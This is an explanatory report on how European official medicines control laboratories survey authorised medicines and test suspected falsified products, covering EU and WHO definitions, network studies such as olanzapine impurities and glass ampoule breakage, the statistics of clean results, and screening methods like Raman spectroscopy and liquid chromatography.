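# Market surveillance and falsified-medicine testing by European control laboratories

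## What control laboratories do, and what approval does not examine

European governments run public laboratories that test medicines for regulators, independently of the manufacturers. They are formally called Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs), or control laboratories for short. Some samples are ordinary packs from pharmacies or wholesalers. Others come from parcels that customs officers stopped or flats that police searched, and the chemist testing these samples may not know what they contain.

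The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) coordinates these laboratories. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and has more members. According to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*, a laboratory can be involved at several stages of a medicine's life. Before approval, it may help the regulator's assessors check the company's application. For sensitive products such as vaccines and blood products, it may test individual batches before they reach the market. Once a medicine is on sale, laboratories select products for testing by risk, at random or in response to an emergency. They also analyse suspected fakes for police, customs and courts.

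"Independent" here means independent of manufacturers. Miquel (2025) explains in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network* that control laboratories either support the regulator or are part of it. A laboratory inside the agency has no commercial stake in a test result, though a bad result may reflect poorly on a decision its own colleagues made.

### What a regulator reviews

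A company normally needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a medicine in the EU. The Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the compromise text of a law that will replace the present one, restates this rule. Authorities assess a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, and grant an authorisation only if its benefits outweigh its risks.

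Most of the evidence comes from the company. Its application contains the results of laboratory work, animal studies and clinical trials. It also describes the ingredients and who makes them, the manufacturing steps in order, and the checks along the way. Assessors read the application, send back questions and can refuse approval. Inspectors check that factories follow good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines consistently. The medicine must also meet the legally binding quality standards of the European Pharmacopoeia.

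One result of this work is the specification, the approved list of tests and limits that every batch must meet. The specification for a blood-pressure tablet with 10 mg of active ingredient (the substance that produces the medicine's effect) might require an average of 9.5 to 10.5 mg per tablet, cap each known impurity at a fraction of a percent, and require most of the ingredient to dissolve within half an hour. A batch that averages 9.2 mg gives an out-of-specification result, and the company should not release it.

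### What the review cannot observe

The approval file describes the medicine the company undertakes to make and includes data from a limited number of early batches. Nearly all of the medicine that patients take is made later. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2020) notes that science has shown that approved products work, but it does not follow that every product on the market meets the approved quality standards.

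The simplest case is a fault in a later batch. For example, a badly set mixer could leave 8 mg in some of the blood-pressure tablets in batch 212 and 12 mg in others. The company tests samples from each batch before release and will often catch such a fault, but it tests only a small share of the tablets and loses money if the batch fails. A control laboratory, which has no stake in the result, can repeat the measurement.

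*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main European Union law on medicines for people, defines a "variation" as an amendment to the approved file or to the terms of the authorisation. A company that moves to a new maker of its active ingredient has to go through the variation procedure. Regulators therefore review changes that companies declare, but they cannot review a change that nobody declares, such as a supplier's switch to a cheaper solvent.

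If the new solvent leaves behind an unexpected impurity, laboratory testing can miss it because the specification may contain no test for it. A laboratory that runs only the specified tests will then pass the tablet. It will find the impurity only if someone suspects it or tests for more than the specification requires.

Before approval, companies keep packs at set temperatures and humidities for months or years and measure what breaks down. Conditions in a delivery van in August or on a bathroom shelf are harder to predict. Patients also split tablets, move them into pill boxes and keep them past their expiry date. A laboratory that tests samples from a pharmacy may detect damage from transport, but not damage that happens after the patient takes the medicine home. To detect that, regulators depend largely on complaints and on pharmacovigilance, the separate system for monitoring the safety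 of medicines in use.

An application also cannot show who will handle a pack between the factory and the patient. According to the World Health Organization's overview *Substandard and falsified medical products*, the problem grows as supply chains become more complex. A product may be made in one country, packaged in a second and sold in a third. Online shops, often unauthorised, give falsified products more ways into the supply chain. At any handover, someone can swap the genuine pack for a copy. Assessors examined the genuine tablet years earlier and could not have examined the copy, but their work gives chemists a known product to compare with the suspect one. Laboratories call this comparison authenticity testing.

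Some products are never submitted to a regulator. They have no approved file or specification, and nobody outside the business has checked the list of ingredients, if there is one. A chemist therefore has no approved limits to test such a product against and must first find out what it is, a step laboratories call screening.

### Kinds of product

Regulators need separate words for these failures because one calls for a recall and a repaired mixer, and another for a criminal investigation. In May 2017, WHO member states adopted a common vocabulary, which is set out in WHO's *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products*. It covers substandard, falsified and "unregistered/unlicensed" products; EU texts call the last group unauthorised. The control laboratories also use the term "medicine in disguise" among themselves.

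| Product | What puts it in this group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised medicine | A regulator has reviewed it and allowed it on the market | A box of paracetamol from a pharmacy, from the company named on the box |
| Substandard medicine | An authorised medicine that fails its quality standards, its specification or both | The same paracetamol, after a mixing fault has left a fifth of the dose out of each tablet |
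| Falsified medicine | Someone has deliberately misrepresented its identity, composition or source | Starch tablets in a copy of the paracetamol box |
| Unauthorised medicine | The regulator for that market has not evaluated or approved it | An honestly labelled painkiller that a seller abroad posts to a European buyer, with no approval in Europe |
| Medicine in disguise | It passes for a supplement, cosmetic or the like but contains an undeclared active ingredient | A "herbal" potency capsule with sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra, which the label leaves out |

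Laboratory tests cannot always tell these groups apart. A tablet missing a fifth of its dose may be substandard or falsified, and the measurement is the same either way. The difference is whether somebody meant to deceive, and a chemist can only supply clues to that, such as the wrong printing on the foil, a filler the real company does not use, or a batch number it never issued. "Suspected illegal product" is therefore a useful label for a sample whose status is still undecided.

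An unauthorised medicine can still be lawful. Under the Council's compromise text, member states may allow one when a doctor orders it for particular patients, or temporarily during an outbreak or a chemical or nuclear emergency.

Medicines in disguise belong to more than one group. EU law treats a product as a medicine if its seller presents it as one, or if it can be used to change how the body works through a pharmacological effect. The potency capsule can meet the second test whatever its label claims. It is then an unapproved medicine with a false statement of its contents, so the EDQM counts medicines in disguise as a type of falsified medicine.

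### The legal definition of a falsified medicine

Directive 2001/83/EC acquired its definition only in 2011, when the EU amended it through Directive 2011/62/EU, often called the Falsified Medicines Directive. A falsified medicinal product is now any medicinal product with a false representation of:

- its identity, including its packaging, labelling, name, ingredients and strength;
- its source, including its manufacturer, its country of manufacture or origin, and the company that holds the authorisation; or
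- its history, including the records of how it travelled through the distribution chain.

The definition leaves out unintentional quality defects, and it does not affect the separate law on intellectual property.

The WHO's shorter definition covers medical products that "deliberately/fraudulently misrepresent their identity, composition or source". Both definitions exclude honest manufacturing mistakes. The WHO's does so by requiring the misrepresentation to be deliberate, whereas under the EU's a false representation is enough, and intention matters only through the exception for quality defects. An inspector applying the EU wording could therefore class a pack as falsified before anyone has worked out who forged it.

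The bigger difference is that the EU definition includes a product's history, which the WHO does not list. Suppose thieves steal genuine vials from a hospital and sell them to a wholesaler with forged papers. Under the EU definition the vials are falsified, because their distribution records are false. The WHO's fuller explanation, which the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reproduces in *Falsified medical products*, covers the substitution, adulteration or reproduction of an authorised product and the manufacture of an unauthorised one. A genuine vial with forged papers does not clearly fit any of these categories. It could also pass every chemical test, at least if it was kept cold. Laboratory analysis can support a case about identity or composition, but proving a false history mostly depends on checking records such as invoices.

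Neither definition concerns trademarks. The WHO used to include "counterfeit" in its name for these products but dropped the term, partly because people confused the problem of dangerous medicines with intellectual property disputes.

In the recitals of Directive 2011/62/EU, the European Union justified the law by citing an "alarming increase" in falsified medicines detected on its territory. According to a European Parliament summary, the law requires a rapid alert to all member states when a suspect product may pose a serious risk, and public announcements within 24 hours if the product is thought to have reached patients. Websites that sell medicines must link to the national authority's site. The law also introduced safety features for most prescription packs, a unique code and a seal that shows tampering. A pharmacist who scans the code learns whether the box is in the system, but the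 scan gives no information about the tablets. Medicines ordered from an illegal website usually aren't scanned.

These rules will move into a new directive. The European Parliament gave final approval to a wider reform of EU medicines legislation on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. Parliament and the member states' Council then still had to sign and publish the directive, which takes effect 20 days after publication, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. The negotiators kept the substance of the provisions on falsified medicines in the compromise text, so the definition should carry over.

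### The European network

The European Commission and the Council of Europe devised the General European OMCL Network (GEON), a network of control laboratories, in 1994, and the EDQM set it up the following year. In March 2025, by Miquel's count, it had 68 members from 42 countries. The countries included every EU country except Malta, nine other European countries and seven partners from further away, such as Australia, Canada and Singapore. In July 2025, the EDQM announced that a laboratory of the Egyptian Drug Authority had joined as an associated member, bringing the total to 69 laboratories from 43 countries, according to GMP Publishing's trade-press notice *EDQM*.

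The EU pays part of the network's costs, and the EDQM acts as its secretariat. The network agrees its work programme each year with national regulators and the European Medicines Agency. Its laboratories work to a common international standard for testing laboratories, audit one another and accept one another's results, so not every laboratory has to run every test. A laboratory that lacks an instrument can look up another that has it and send the sample there.

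In its early years the network mainly did planned testing of products chosen by risk. According to the EDQM, many laboratories began to shift in the 2000s towards testing falsified and illegal medicines sent by customs, police, food inspectors and courts, such as a suspicious white powder from a police seizure. Unlike in planned testing, the laboratory may not know what a police sample is supposed to be or have a specification to test it against. Its findings may also be used as evidence in court.

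At first each laboratory did this work largely on its own, but in 2005 the network decided to coordinate it better. A shared store of test reports, the forerunner of today's Know-X database, followed in 2006. In 2007 the EDQM began sending laboratories blind samples to see whether they could identify the contents. In 2011 the network created a working group on falsified medicines, which now has members from 24 laboratories and meets twice a year. The group exchanges findings on suspect samples, works out what training the laboratories need and plans joint studies of illegal products.

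The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the MEDICRIME Convention in December 2010, and it came into force in January 2016, according to *2026 MEDICRIME Conference* (Wahl, 2026). The convention requires states to criminalise making, supplying and trafficking falsified medical products, as well as forging the documents. It also provides for health authorities, police and customs to share information, and its explanatory report mentions control laboratories. The Council of Europe lists 23 ratifications, only 15 of them by its own member states, which leaves much of Europe outside the treaty.

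The network still does planned testing alongside its work on samples from police and customs. It runs one programme with the European Medicines Agency for medicines with EU-wide authorisation and another for medicines that several countries have authorised through shared procedures. It also runs market surveillance studies, in which several laboratories examine one group of products under common rules.

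## Planned surveys of authorised medicines

The European network has tested over 4,470 samples of finished medicines in more than 60 market surveillance studies since 1999, according to the EDQM. It mainly studies medicines that national regulators authorised separately, to check that patients in different countries get comparable quality.

### How a study runs

No country can test every medicine it has approved, so each must choose which ones to test. EDQM's position paper *Incorporation of a risk based approach in Market surveillance testing of OMCLs* urges laboratories to choose by risk, and Denmark has automated much of this work. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026), a database gives medicines a risk score based on how much they are used, how long ago the laboratory last checked them, complaints from patients and health professionals, and the findings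 of earlier checks and inspections. Staff then select projects by theme, such as old products or vaginal preparations, and adjust them to the situation.

A scoring system is less useful once companies can predict the scores. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025) explains that the laboratory has to keep changing its model so that it does not become predictable. A manufacturer that knew its tablet would not be tested for three years would have less reason to avoid shortcuts that save money.

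Each country then collects samples under its own procedures, and the source of the packs affects what the tests can show. Danish staff take medicines with EU-wide authorisation from wholesalers. For two recent market surveillance studies, however, they got all their samples directly from the companies that hold the authorisations. Tests on those packs could not detect damage from transport. The companies also knew which packs the laboratory would test. Nothing suggests that they sent their best batches, but buying from pharmacies would rule out that possibility.

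The laboratories follow a common protocol, so that a result from Lisbon means the same as one from Copenhagen. For tablets, the protocol usually draws on these tests:

- Identity: is the active ingredient the one on the label?
- Content: how much of it is there? The chemist usually grinds several tablets together and measures the average.
- Uniformity: does each tablet contain about the same amount?
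- Dissolution: how much of the ingredient dissolves within a set time in warm, stirred liquid that roughly imitates the gut?
- Impurities: how much is there of each unwanted substance left over from manufacture or formed as the medicine ages? Chemists call most of these "related substances".

Uniformity needs a calculation. In the European Pharmacopoeia's general test, the chemist measures ten tablets one at a time, expresses each result as a percentage of the labelled dose, and works out an acceptance value:

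AV = |M − x̄| + 2.4s

Here x̄ is the average of the ten results and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. M is a target value, which equals x̄ when x̄ is between 98.5% and 101.5%. The tablets pass if AV is 15 or less. If it is higher, the chemist measures another twenty tablets before deciding.

If a mixer is badly set, five of ten 10 mg blood-pressure tablets might contain 8 mg and the other five 12 mg. The tablets would pass the content test because their average is exactly 10 mg, but the standard deviation would be about 21%, giving an acceptance value of about 51.

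When a result falls outside the limits, the laboratory must first rule out an error of its own. It then reports the result to the regulator, and the company must explain it. In Denmark, a case that might call for a recall goes to a separate unit of the agency, which weighs the fault against the need to keep the medicine available. If only one company sells a heart medicine, for example, withdrawing it could harm patients more than leaving a slightly weak batch on sale.

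For medicines with EU-wide authorisation, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks the company to withdraw the affected batches if the defect is a risk to health, and a national authority sends a rapid alert. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, a class 1 recall is for a life-threatening or serious risk, and class 2 is for a defect that may cause harm or incorrect treatment but is not serious. Class 3 is for defects that are unlikely to cause harm, including a simple failure to meet the specification. The response to an out-of-specification result can therefore range from an urgent recall to a letter asking the company to correct its paperwork.

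### Olanzapine and the meaning of "failed"

In 2023, the network finished a study of olanzapine, a medicine for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Twenty-one laboratories from ten countries tested 209 samples of generic tablets and 36 samples of the active ingredient. The EDQM reports that every tablet sample passed for identity, content, uniformity and dissolution. Eight of the 36 active-ingredient samples (22%) exceeded the European Pharmacopoeia's limits for impurities.

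For three of the eight olanzapine samples, the company's specification and test method differ from the Pharmacopoeia's, and those samples passed when chemists used the company's method. The results therefore do not show that a fifth of Europe's olanzapine is impure.

The same powder can pass one test and fail the other because of how chemists measure impurities. They usually dissolve the sample and push it through a column packed with fine particles, which slows some substances more than others, so each impurity should reach the detector at a different time and appear as a separate peak. With a different column or liquid, two peaks can merge, or a small one can disappear under the medicine's large peak. Detectors also respond more strongly to some substances than to others. An impurity limit, such as 0.15%, is therefore meaningful only when the measurement method is specified.

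In this study, a sample "failed" if it exceeded the Pharmacopoeia's limit. Three of the failed samples did not breach the company's own specification. The EDQM gives no such explanation for the other five, which makes them more worrying.

The three are still worth following up. The Pharmacopoeia's general rules let a company use another method, with the regulator's agreement, if it gives the same pass or fail result as the official one, but here the two methods gave different results. Either the company's method fails to detect an impurity or the official method does not suit the way that company makes olanzapine. If the official method is unsuitable, the network can use the results to argue for revising the Pharmacopoeia, which is one purpose of these studies.

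The tablets' clean results are also limited, because none of the four tests covered impurities. The study is good evidence that the tablets contained the right amount of olanzapine and released it properly, but not that they were free of the impurities found in the powder.

### Rosuvastatin, alendronic acid and lenalidomide

Rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, was an obvious choice for a study. In a notice about a new Pharmacopoeia standard for the tablets, EDQM (2019) called it one of the most widely used and prescribed medicines. It was also the first medicine made by several companies to get a Pharmacopoeia standard for the finished product. Fourteen laboratories, each from a different country, signed up for the study in 2023.

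The Danish Medicines Agency tested 29 products and 21 samples of active ingredient for it, and all of them met their limits. The laboratory also ran its own test for residual solvents, traces of the liquids used to make the ingredient, and again found nothing outside the limits. Such a test might detect a supplier's undeclared switch to a cheaper solvent. The Danish results cover only one of the fourteen countries.

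The network tested tablets of alendronic acid, an osteoporosis medicine, mainly for how quickly they break up. The substance can injure the gullet, so a tablet that breaks up before it reaches the stomach is a hazard. Denmark tested all six products on its market, and the Danish Medicines Agency reports that each met its specification. Four of the specifications set a minimum disintegration time of between 30 seconds and a minute. The other two set no minimum, so those products could pass even if their tablets broke up too early.

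Denmark contributed more to a study of the cancer medicine lenalidomide, with 29 products and 23 samples of active ingredient from six companies. All of these also passed. The chemists tested the active ingredient against draft Pharmacopoeia standards, which let the drafters try the standards on real samples before the limits became binding.

### Glass in the ampoules

The ampoule study followed reports of quality problems in Hungary. Ampoules are small sealed glass containers for liquid medicines, usually injections, and users open them by snapping off the neck. The reports concerned ampoules with a "one-point cut", a small scored mark that shows where the neck should break. The Hungarian control laboratory carried out a national study and, in 2021, proposed that the network investigate.

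According to EDQM's *MSS061 Breaking of glass ampoules*, nine laboratories examined 2,190 ampoules from 138 samples between November 2021 and August 2023. They inspected each sealed ampoule, opened it by hand, and then looked at the glass and the liquid.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sealed: packaging intact and within specification | 99.7% of ampoules |
| Sealed: no visible particles | 99.5% |
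| Opened: ampoule shattered | 12% |
| Opened: glass particles formed | 31% |
| Opened: sharp edges that could injure someone | 32% |
| Liquid drawn out: contained glass particles | 23% |

The wider comparison did not support the original suspicion about one-point-cut ampoules. Glass particles formed in 22% of them, compared with more than half of the ampoules of other types. However, one-point-cut ampoules shattered more often than those with a break ring, a coloured band around the neck (15% against 5%). A hospital that switched from one-point-cut to break-ring ampoules would therefore have fewer shattered ampoules but more glass particles.

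Glass particles smaller than 0.8 mm can pass through an 18-gauge needle, a fairly wide needle that nurses often use to draw up medicine. The EDQM considers this a serious risk to patients' health. *Glass particles in drugs that are delivered in glass ampules*, from SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses health technology, also warns that the particles might reach patients through an injection or infusion. The study measured how often glass gets into the liquid, but it did not follow patients to find out how often the glass harms them.

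An assessor who reviewed any one of these medicines would have had little chance of spotting the problem. The fault rarely appears until someone opens the ampoule, so a company inspecting sealed ampoules before release would find nearly all of them clean, as would a control laboratory that repeated the inspection. The EDQM also found that the approval file contains very little about the composition of the glass or how the ampoule maker produces it.

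Assessors also work on one medicine at a time. Suppose a hospital complains about glass in an injectable painkiller. The company checks the batch, finds that it behaves like its other batches, and closes the case. Every maker of injections could do the same in good faith. Someone has to open ampoules from many companies to see that they break in much the same way.

The laboratories concluded that the glass of the ampoule was the sole cause and that the batch, product and manufacturer made no difference. The range of products supports this conclusion, but the published charts break the results down by volume and type of opening, not by manufacturer, so readers cannot check part of it. People also opened the ampoules by hand, and their skill at this varies.

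This finding is difficult to act on because regulators can hardly recall every medicine in a glass ampoule, as they could a bad batch. In 2025, Danish health workers complained about brittle ampoules, one of which had cut someone. The Danish Medicines Agency's laboratory confirmed that the ampoules were hard to open and advised the company to tell users how to open them.

### Results from the joint programme and from Denmark

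Most planned testing takes place outside the market surveillance studies. The largest shared effort covers medicines that several countries approved together. Under mutual recognition, one country approves a medicine and others accept its assessment. Under the decentralised procedure, a company applies to several countries at once and one of them leads the review. Both procedures lead to the same medicine being sold in many countries, all of which can use one laboratory's results.

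Laboratories take part voluntarily and put their results into a shared database, which held more than 17,800 records by the end of 2023. According to the EDQM, a country that tests one product gains access, on average, to results for nine tested by other countries. In 2023, the latest year with results on the EDQM's page about the scheme, laboratories completed about 1,300 projects. Rosuvastatin and olanzapine were among the medicines they tested most often. About 15% of the products were for animals.

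The laboratory reported at least one out-of-specification result in 3.4% of the projects (roughly 44). Another category, "regulatory issues", accounted for 0.5%. The separate programme for medicines with EU-wide authorisation is much smaller, with 45 products listed for 2023. Its testing had produced one out-of-specification result by the end of that year, according to EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*.

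In 2025 Denmark's laboratory called in 229 finished products, and 61.8% of its controls ended as "Not OK", up from 39.8% the year before. This rate is much higher than the figures above, but it counts something different. A control can include a laboratory analysis, a review of the company's documents, a check of the label, or all three, and a single remark on any of them makes the whole control "Not OK". Most of the problems in 2025 concerned labelling, followed by documents. None came from laboratory analysis, apart from a few positive results on suspected illegal products, which the agency counts in the same total.

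Some of the labelling problems matter to patients. In another market surveillance study, in 2024, the Danish laboratory checked 44 packs of pregabalin, a medicine for epilepsy and nerve pain. It found print that was too small, unreadable expiry dates and seals that did not show tampering properly. In a separate project on seals, covering 213 products from 148 companies, about one pack in ten had a faulty seal. These were stickers that someone could peel off without leaving a trace.

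The document reviews uncovered a change to a test method that a manufacturer had made without asking the regulator. In 2025 Danish inspectors had doubts about the manufacturer and asked the laboratory to test two of its products. Both met every limit. But when the chemists followed the approved method for one of them, they could not completely dissolve the reference standard, which is used to make the solution of known strength against which they measure the medicine. The company's own laboratory had already changed the amount of solvent in its routine testing.

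If a standard does not dissolve fully, its solution is weaker than the chemist assumes, which makes the medicine look stronger than it is. If the solution is 5% too weak, a tablet with 9.5 mg reads as 10 mg. The company had used the faulty solution when it validated the method, a step meant to show that a test measures correctly, and it had never validated the version it was using.

A check on another company, which had bought many products from competitors, showed that it too had made changes without approval, altering some test methods when it moved them to a new laboratory. The Danish chemists found these undeclared changes by trying to follow the procedures described in the file.

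### What a clean result proves

The olanzapine laboratories found no failures in 209 tablet samples. That does not prove a failure rate of zero, but it does put a ceiling on the rate. If a fraction p of all samples would fail, the chance that n samples picked at random all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)²⁰⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/209) ≈ 1.4%

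If the true defect rate were above 1.4%, all 209 samples would pass less than one time in twenty. By the same formula, if 1% of packs are defective, the chance that 30 samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

| Samples tested | Chance of catching a defect in 1% of packs | Chance of catching a defect in 5% of packs | 95% upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 39% |
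| 30 | 26% | 79% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 3.0% |
| 209 | 88% | over 99% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% | 1.0% |

The row for six samples shows how little a survey of one small national market can establish. Denmark tested every alendronic acid product on sale there, but six samples are very weak evidence about other batches. Pooling results across countries is the obvious remedy.

These numbers hold only if the samples are random, meaning that every pack had the same chance of selection, and independent, meaning that the result for one sample does not help predict the result for another. Independence is doubtful for tablets, because several of the 209 samples may have come from the same manufacturer, or from different brands that buy their olanzapine from one supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 manufacturers made all the samples and that each manufacturer's tablets are either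 all faulty or all sound. The laboratories would then have 20 independent results instead of 209, and the upper bound would rise from 1.4% to 14%.

Choosing products by risk breaks the other condition. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 100 score high on the risk model and 10% of those are faulty, compared with 1% of the remaining 900. The true rate for the whole market is 1.9%. A laboratory that tests 80 high-risk products and 20 of the others should expect about eight failures, or 8%, which is roughly four times the market rate. For this reason, the joint programme's 3.4% is not an estimate of the proportion of European medicines that are substandard.

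Weighting each group properly could correct for this, but only if the laboratories recorded how likely each product was to be chosen and ran enough tests in every group. If twenty tests of low-risk products found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 14% for those products, which make up nine-tenths of the market.

If the risk model works, a clean result from high-risk products is especially reassuring, because the rest should be better still. But a model that relies on complaints will do badly with faults that patients cannot notice, such as traces of an impurity that raises the risk of cancer over many years. A medicine with that fault could have a low risk score, and the laboratory might never test it.

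Laboratories can partly make up for this by testing for a particular hazard after a warning. In 2018 companies recalled the blood-pressure medicine valsartan in many countries because some batches contained nitrosamines, a group of impurities that probably cause cancer. In 2024 the Danish Medicines Agency screened 17 valsartan products for two nitrosamines and found neither. The results are useful evidence about those two impurities, but the screening depended on someone else discovering the danger first.

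### Does it find enough to be worth the cost?

The case against planned testing is that public laboratories use skilled staff and expensive equipment to test medicines that nearly always pass. Denmark's laboratory employed the equivalent of 32 full-time staff in 2025 and found no failures among the authorised medicines it analysed that year. Other channels find far more defects. The EMA received 553 notifications of suspected quality defects in 2025 and confirmed 167 of them, whereas the testing programme for the same class of medicines produced one out-of-specification result in 2023. The difference in years cannot explain a gap this large.

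In *Import Testing*, the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers (IFPMA) makes the related argument that companies' quality systems now make repeat testing on import redundant. According to the UK government's *The future strategy for batch testing of medicinal products in Great Britain*, most respondents to its consultation opposed import testing for medicines from a list of approved countries, warning of extra cost and disruption to supply. The concern about supply applies much less to market surveillance, which samples a few packs of a medicine already on sale and does not hold up a shipment. The objection to duplicate testing also applies to surveillance, at least where a control laboratory simply repeats the company's tests.

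The network adopted a position paper on the benefits of market surveillance studies in May 2023. EDQM's *The advantages and benefits of the CAP surveillance project* (2013), which concerns medicines with EU-wide authorisation, had already responded to the criticism that testing finds few faulty products. By then laboratories had tested more than 1,700 batches and found about two out-of-specification results a year. The network argued that the low number of failures does not indicate poor sampling, and that the many passes are direct, independent evidence of good quality. It also cited a batch that a company had to recall in 2006 after surveillance testing found a serious fault.

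Its other arguments do not depend on the number of failures. Because some products are picked at random, companies know their products could be tested at any time. Laboratories that regularly run difficult methods will be ready to run them in a crisis. Repeating a company's tests also shows chemists whether those tests are good, and the network says this has led to many improvements.

The argument about test methods is the best supported, for example by the Danish discoveries of undeclared changes. The value of readiness is also plausible, but the network gives no figure for it or for the cost of the programme. Deterrence is harder to judge because nobody can count the shortcuts it prevented.

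The network's interpretation of its low failure rate is weaker, because a laboratory will find few failures if medicines are good, but also if it tests the wrong medicines or runs the wrong tests. The network could learn more by setting aside a share of its tests for products drawn at random and publishing their failure rate next to the rate for products chosen by risk. If the products chosen by risk failed no more often than the random ones, the scoring would not be identifying the medicines more likely to fail. The random tests would also give an unbiased estimate of how many authorised medicines are substandard, which Europe's risk-based programmes cannot.

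## How laboratories identify an unknown product, and how their accuracy is tested

A laboratory does authenticity testing on a suspected illegal product when the police or the regulator want to know whether it is genuine, and screening when they want to know what it contains.

The European network adopted an aide-memoire on this work in 2007 and revised it in 2016, and WHO (2018) reprints it in a guide to testing suspected falsified medicines. Laboratories can use its decision tree to choose a protocol. They test the authenticity of a pack that looks like a licensed medicine, and they screen a supplement that declares no medicine. If a product names its active ingredient but has no approval in the country, the priority is to check that it contains that ingredient.

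### Testing a suspected copy

Suppose a pharmacist finds a spelling mistake on a box of blood-pressure tablets. An inspector photographs the box, writes down its batch number and supplier, and seals it in a bag. From then on, everyone who handles the box signs and dates a record called the chain of custody. If the record has a gap, a defence lawyer can argue that somebody swapped the tablets on the way to the laboratory.

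Under the model procedure in WHO's guide, the laboratory divides the sample into three parts. It uses one to inspect the packaging and another for chemical analysis, and keeps the third untouched for any further investigation.

The chemist also needs genuine tablets for comparison. Because these vary, the aide-memoire recommends getting three batches from the company, ideally including the one named on the suspect box, and samples from every factory that makes the product. If factories in Ireland and Spain buy their lactose from different suppliers, for example, a chemist who has only Irish tablets could mistake a genuine Spanish one for a fake.

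The chemist inspects the packaging before doing any chemical analysis, comparing the printing, batch number, hologram and leaflet with the genuine ones, and may check what kind of plastic the blister is made of. Next, the chemist examines the tablets' size, colour, coating and score line. The chemist then grinds up at least one tablet, checks whether it contains the right amount of the right active ingredient, and compares its other ingredients with those of the genuine product. A dissolution test can show whether the suspect tablets release the medicine at the same rate as the genuine ones.

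The tests in the specification are not enough to identify an unknown product. According to the guide, they are designed to catch problems that arise in the approved manufacturing process, whereas a forger uses a different process. A forger who uses the right amount of the right active ingredient could pass the test for content. The fillers and coating are harder to match because the forger would have to know the company's recipe.

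If the tablets contain none of the ingredient on the label, the laboratory can switch to screening to find out what they do contain.

The laboratory normally reports only whether the sample is consistent with the genuine product. According to the aide-memoire, a laboratory cannot usually prove from testing alone that a product is counterfeit. The sample might differ because the real company changed a supplier without telling anyone, or match because thieves stole genuine stock and forged the papers. Someone has to check the company's records to rule out these explanations.

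The laboratory depends on the company named on the pack for comparison samples, technical details and sometimes the final confirmation. The company has an interest in the outcome, since a forgery would embarrass it less than a bad batch from its own factory. A laboratory can reduce this dependence by also buying packs from ordinary pharmacies. Careless wording can also harm the company, so WHO advises authorities to call it the "stated manufacturer" in public to avoid accusing it of making the fake.

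### Testing a product of unknown content

Customs officers stop a parcel of capsules labelled "100% natural". The label lists ginseng and names no manufacturer. The laboratory keeps the same custody records as before, but it has no genuine product to compare the capsules with.

The chemist first checks the product's name, the pictures on the box and the seller's website for signs of what it might contain. If they suggest that a capsule is for erections, for example, sildenafil and related drugs are the obvious candidates. The chemist then dissolves the contents, separates the mixture and compares each substance with a library of known medicines. If one matches, the chemist confirms it against a reference standard, a sample of that substance whose identity and purity are already established.

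Some laboratories identify a substance without measuring its amount, and the aide-memoire accepts either practice. The presence of sildenafil may be enough for a prosecutor, but a doctor treating someone who collapsed after taking two capsules would want to know the dose.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. In 2025 the Danish Medicines Agency screened six suspected illegal products and found undeclared active ingredients in four. It also screened 24 sleep supplements in a joint project with the food authority and found none. The second result means only that the chemists found no undeclared ingredients their method could detect, and how much it could have missed depends on the technique.

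### Infrared and Raman spectroscopy

The bonds in a molecule vibrate, and different bonds absorb infrared light at different frequencies. An infrared spectrometer records which frequencies a sample absorbs. In Raman spectroscopy, the chemist shines a laser at the sample and measures the scattered light that has changed colour, which is less than a ten-millionth of the total. Both methods produce a pattern that a computer can compare with a library of reference patterns.

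Screening devices are fast, and some are handheld. WHO (2026) puts a typical analysis at about two minutes in draft guidance on screening technologies that it released for comment in June. An inspector can often take a Raman reading through a clear, unopened blister pack.

According to the draft, these methods generally cannot detect an active ingredient that makes up less than 1–2% of the product's weight. In a 500 mg tablet that is 5 to 10 mg, so 1 mg of a strong sedative would go unnoticed. Raman light penetrates only a few hundredths of a millimetre, and a white coating of titanium dioxide can hide what is underneath. Coloured and herbal products may also glow under the laser and mask the signal.

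Near-infrared light reaches deeper, up to several millimetres. Its spectrum also depends on physical properties such as particle size and density, so it can sometimes distinguish a genuine tablet from a copy with the same active ingredient. This makes it more useful for authenticity testing than for screening. Nobody sells a near-infrared library of finished medicines, so each laboratory has to build its own.

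Quick methods are particularly poor at measuring dose. According to the draft, most screening technologies fail to flag a tablet with 80% of the declared amount, and they often pass one with only half. A "PASS" from a handheld device means the right substance is probably present, but it may give little information about the amount.

### Liquid chromatography and the reference standard

To measure the amount properly, a laboratory usually uses liquid chromatography, the method the olanzapine chemists used for impurities. A substance's retention time is the time it takes to pass through the column. The detector often measures how much ultraviolet light the emerging liquid absorbs.

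Since detectors do not respond equally to every substance, the size of a peak has no meaning in milligrams by itself. The chemist therefore runs a solution of the reference standard at a known strength:

concentration in sample = concentration of standard × (sample peak area ÷ standard peak area)

Suppose a standard solution with 0.10 mg of sildenafil per millilitre gives a peak area of 2,000. A chemist dissolves the contents of one capsule in a litre of liquid and gets an area of 1,500. The sample solution contains 0.10 × 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.075 mg per millilitre, so the capsule held 75 mg. Any error in the standard carries over into the result. If the standard was only 90% pure and the chemist treated it as pure, the capsule held 67.5 mg, not 75 mg.

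A newly invented substance may have no reference standard for sale. If the substance is closely related to sildenafil, the chemist can use sildenafil as the standard instead, but this gives only an estimate, with an error of unknown size.

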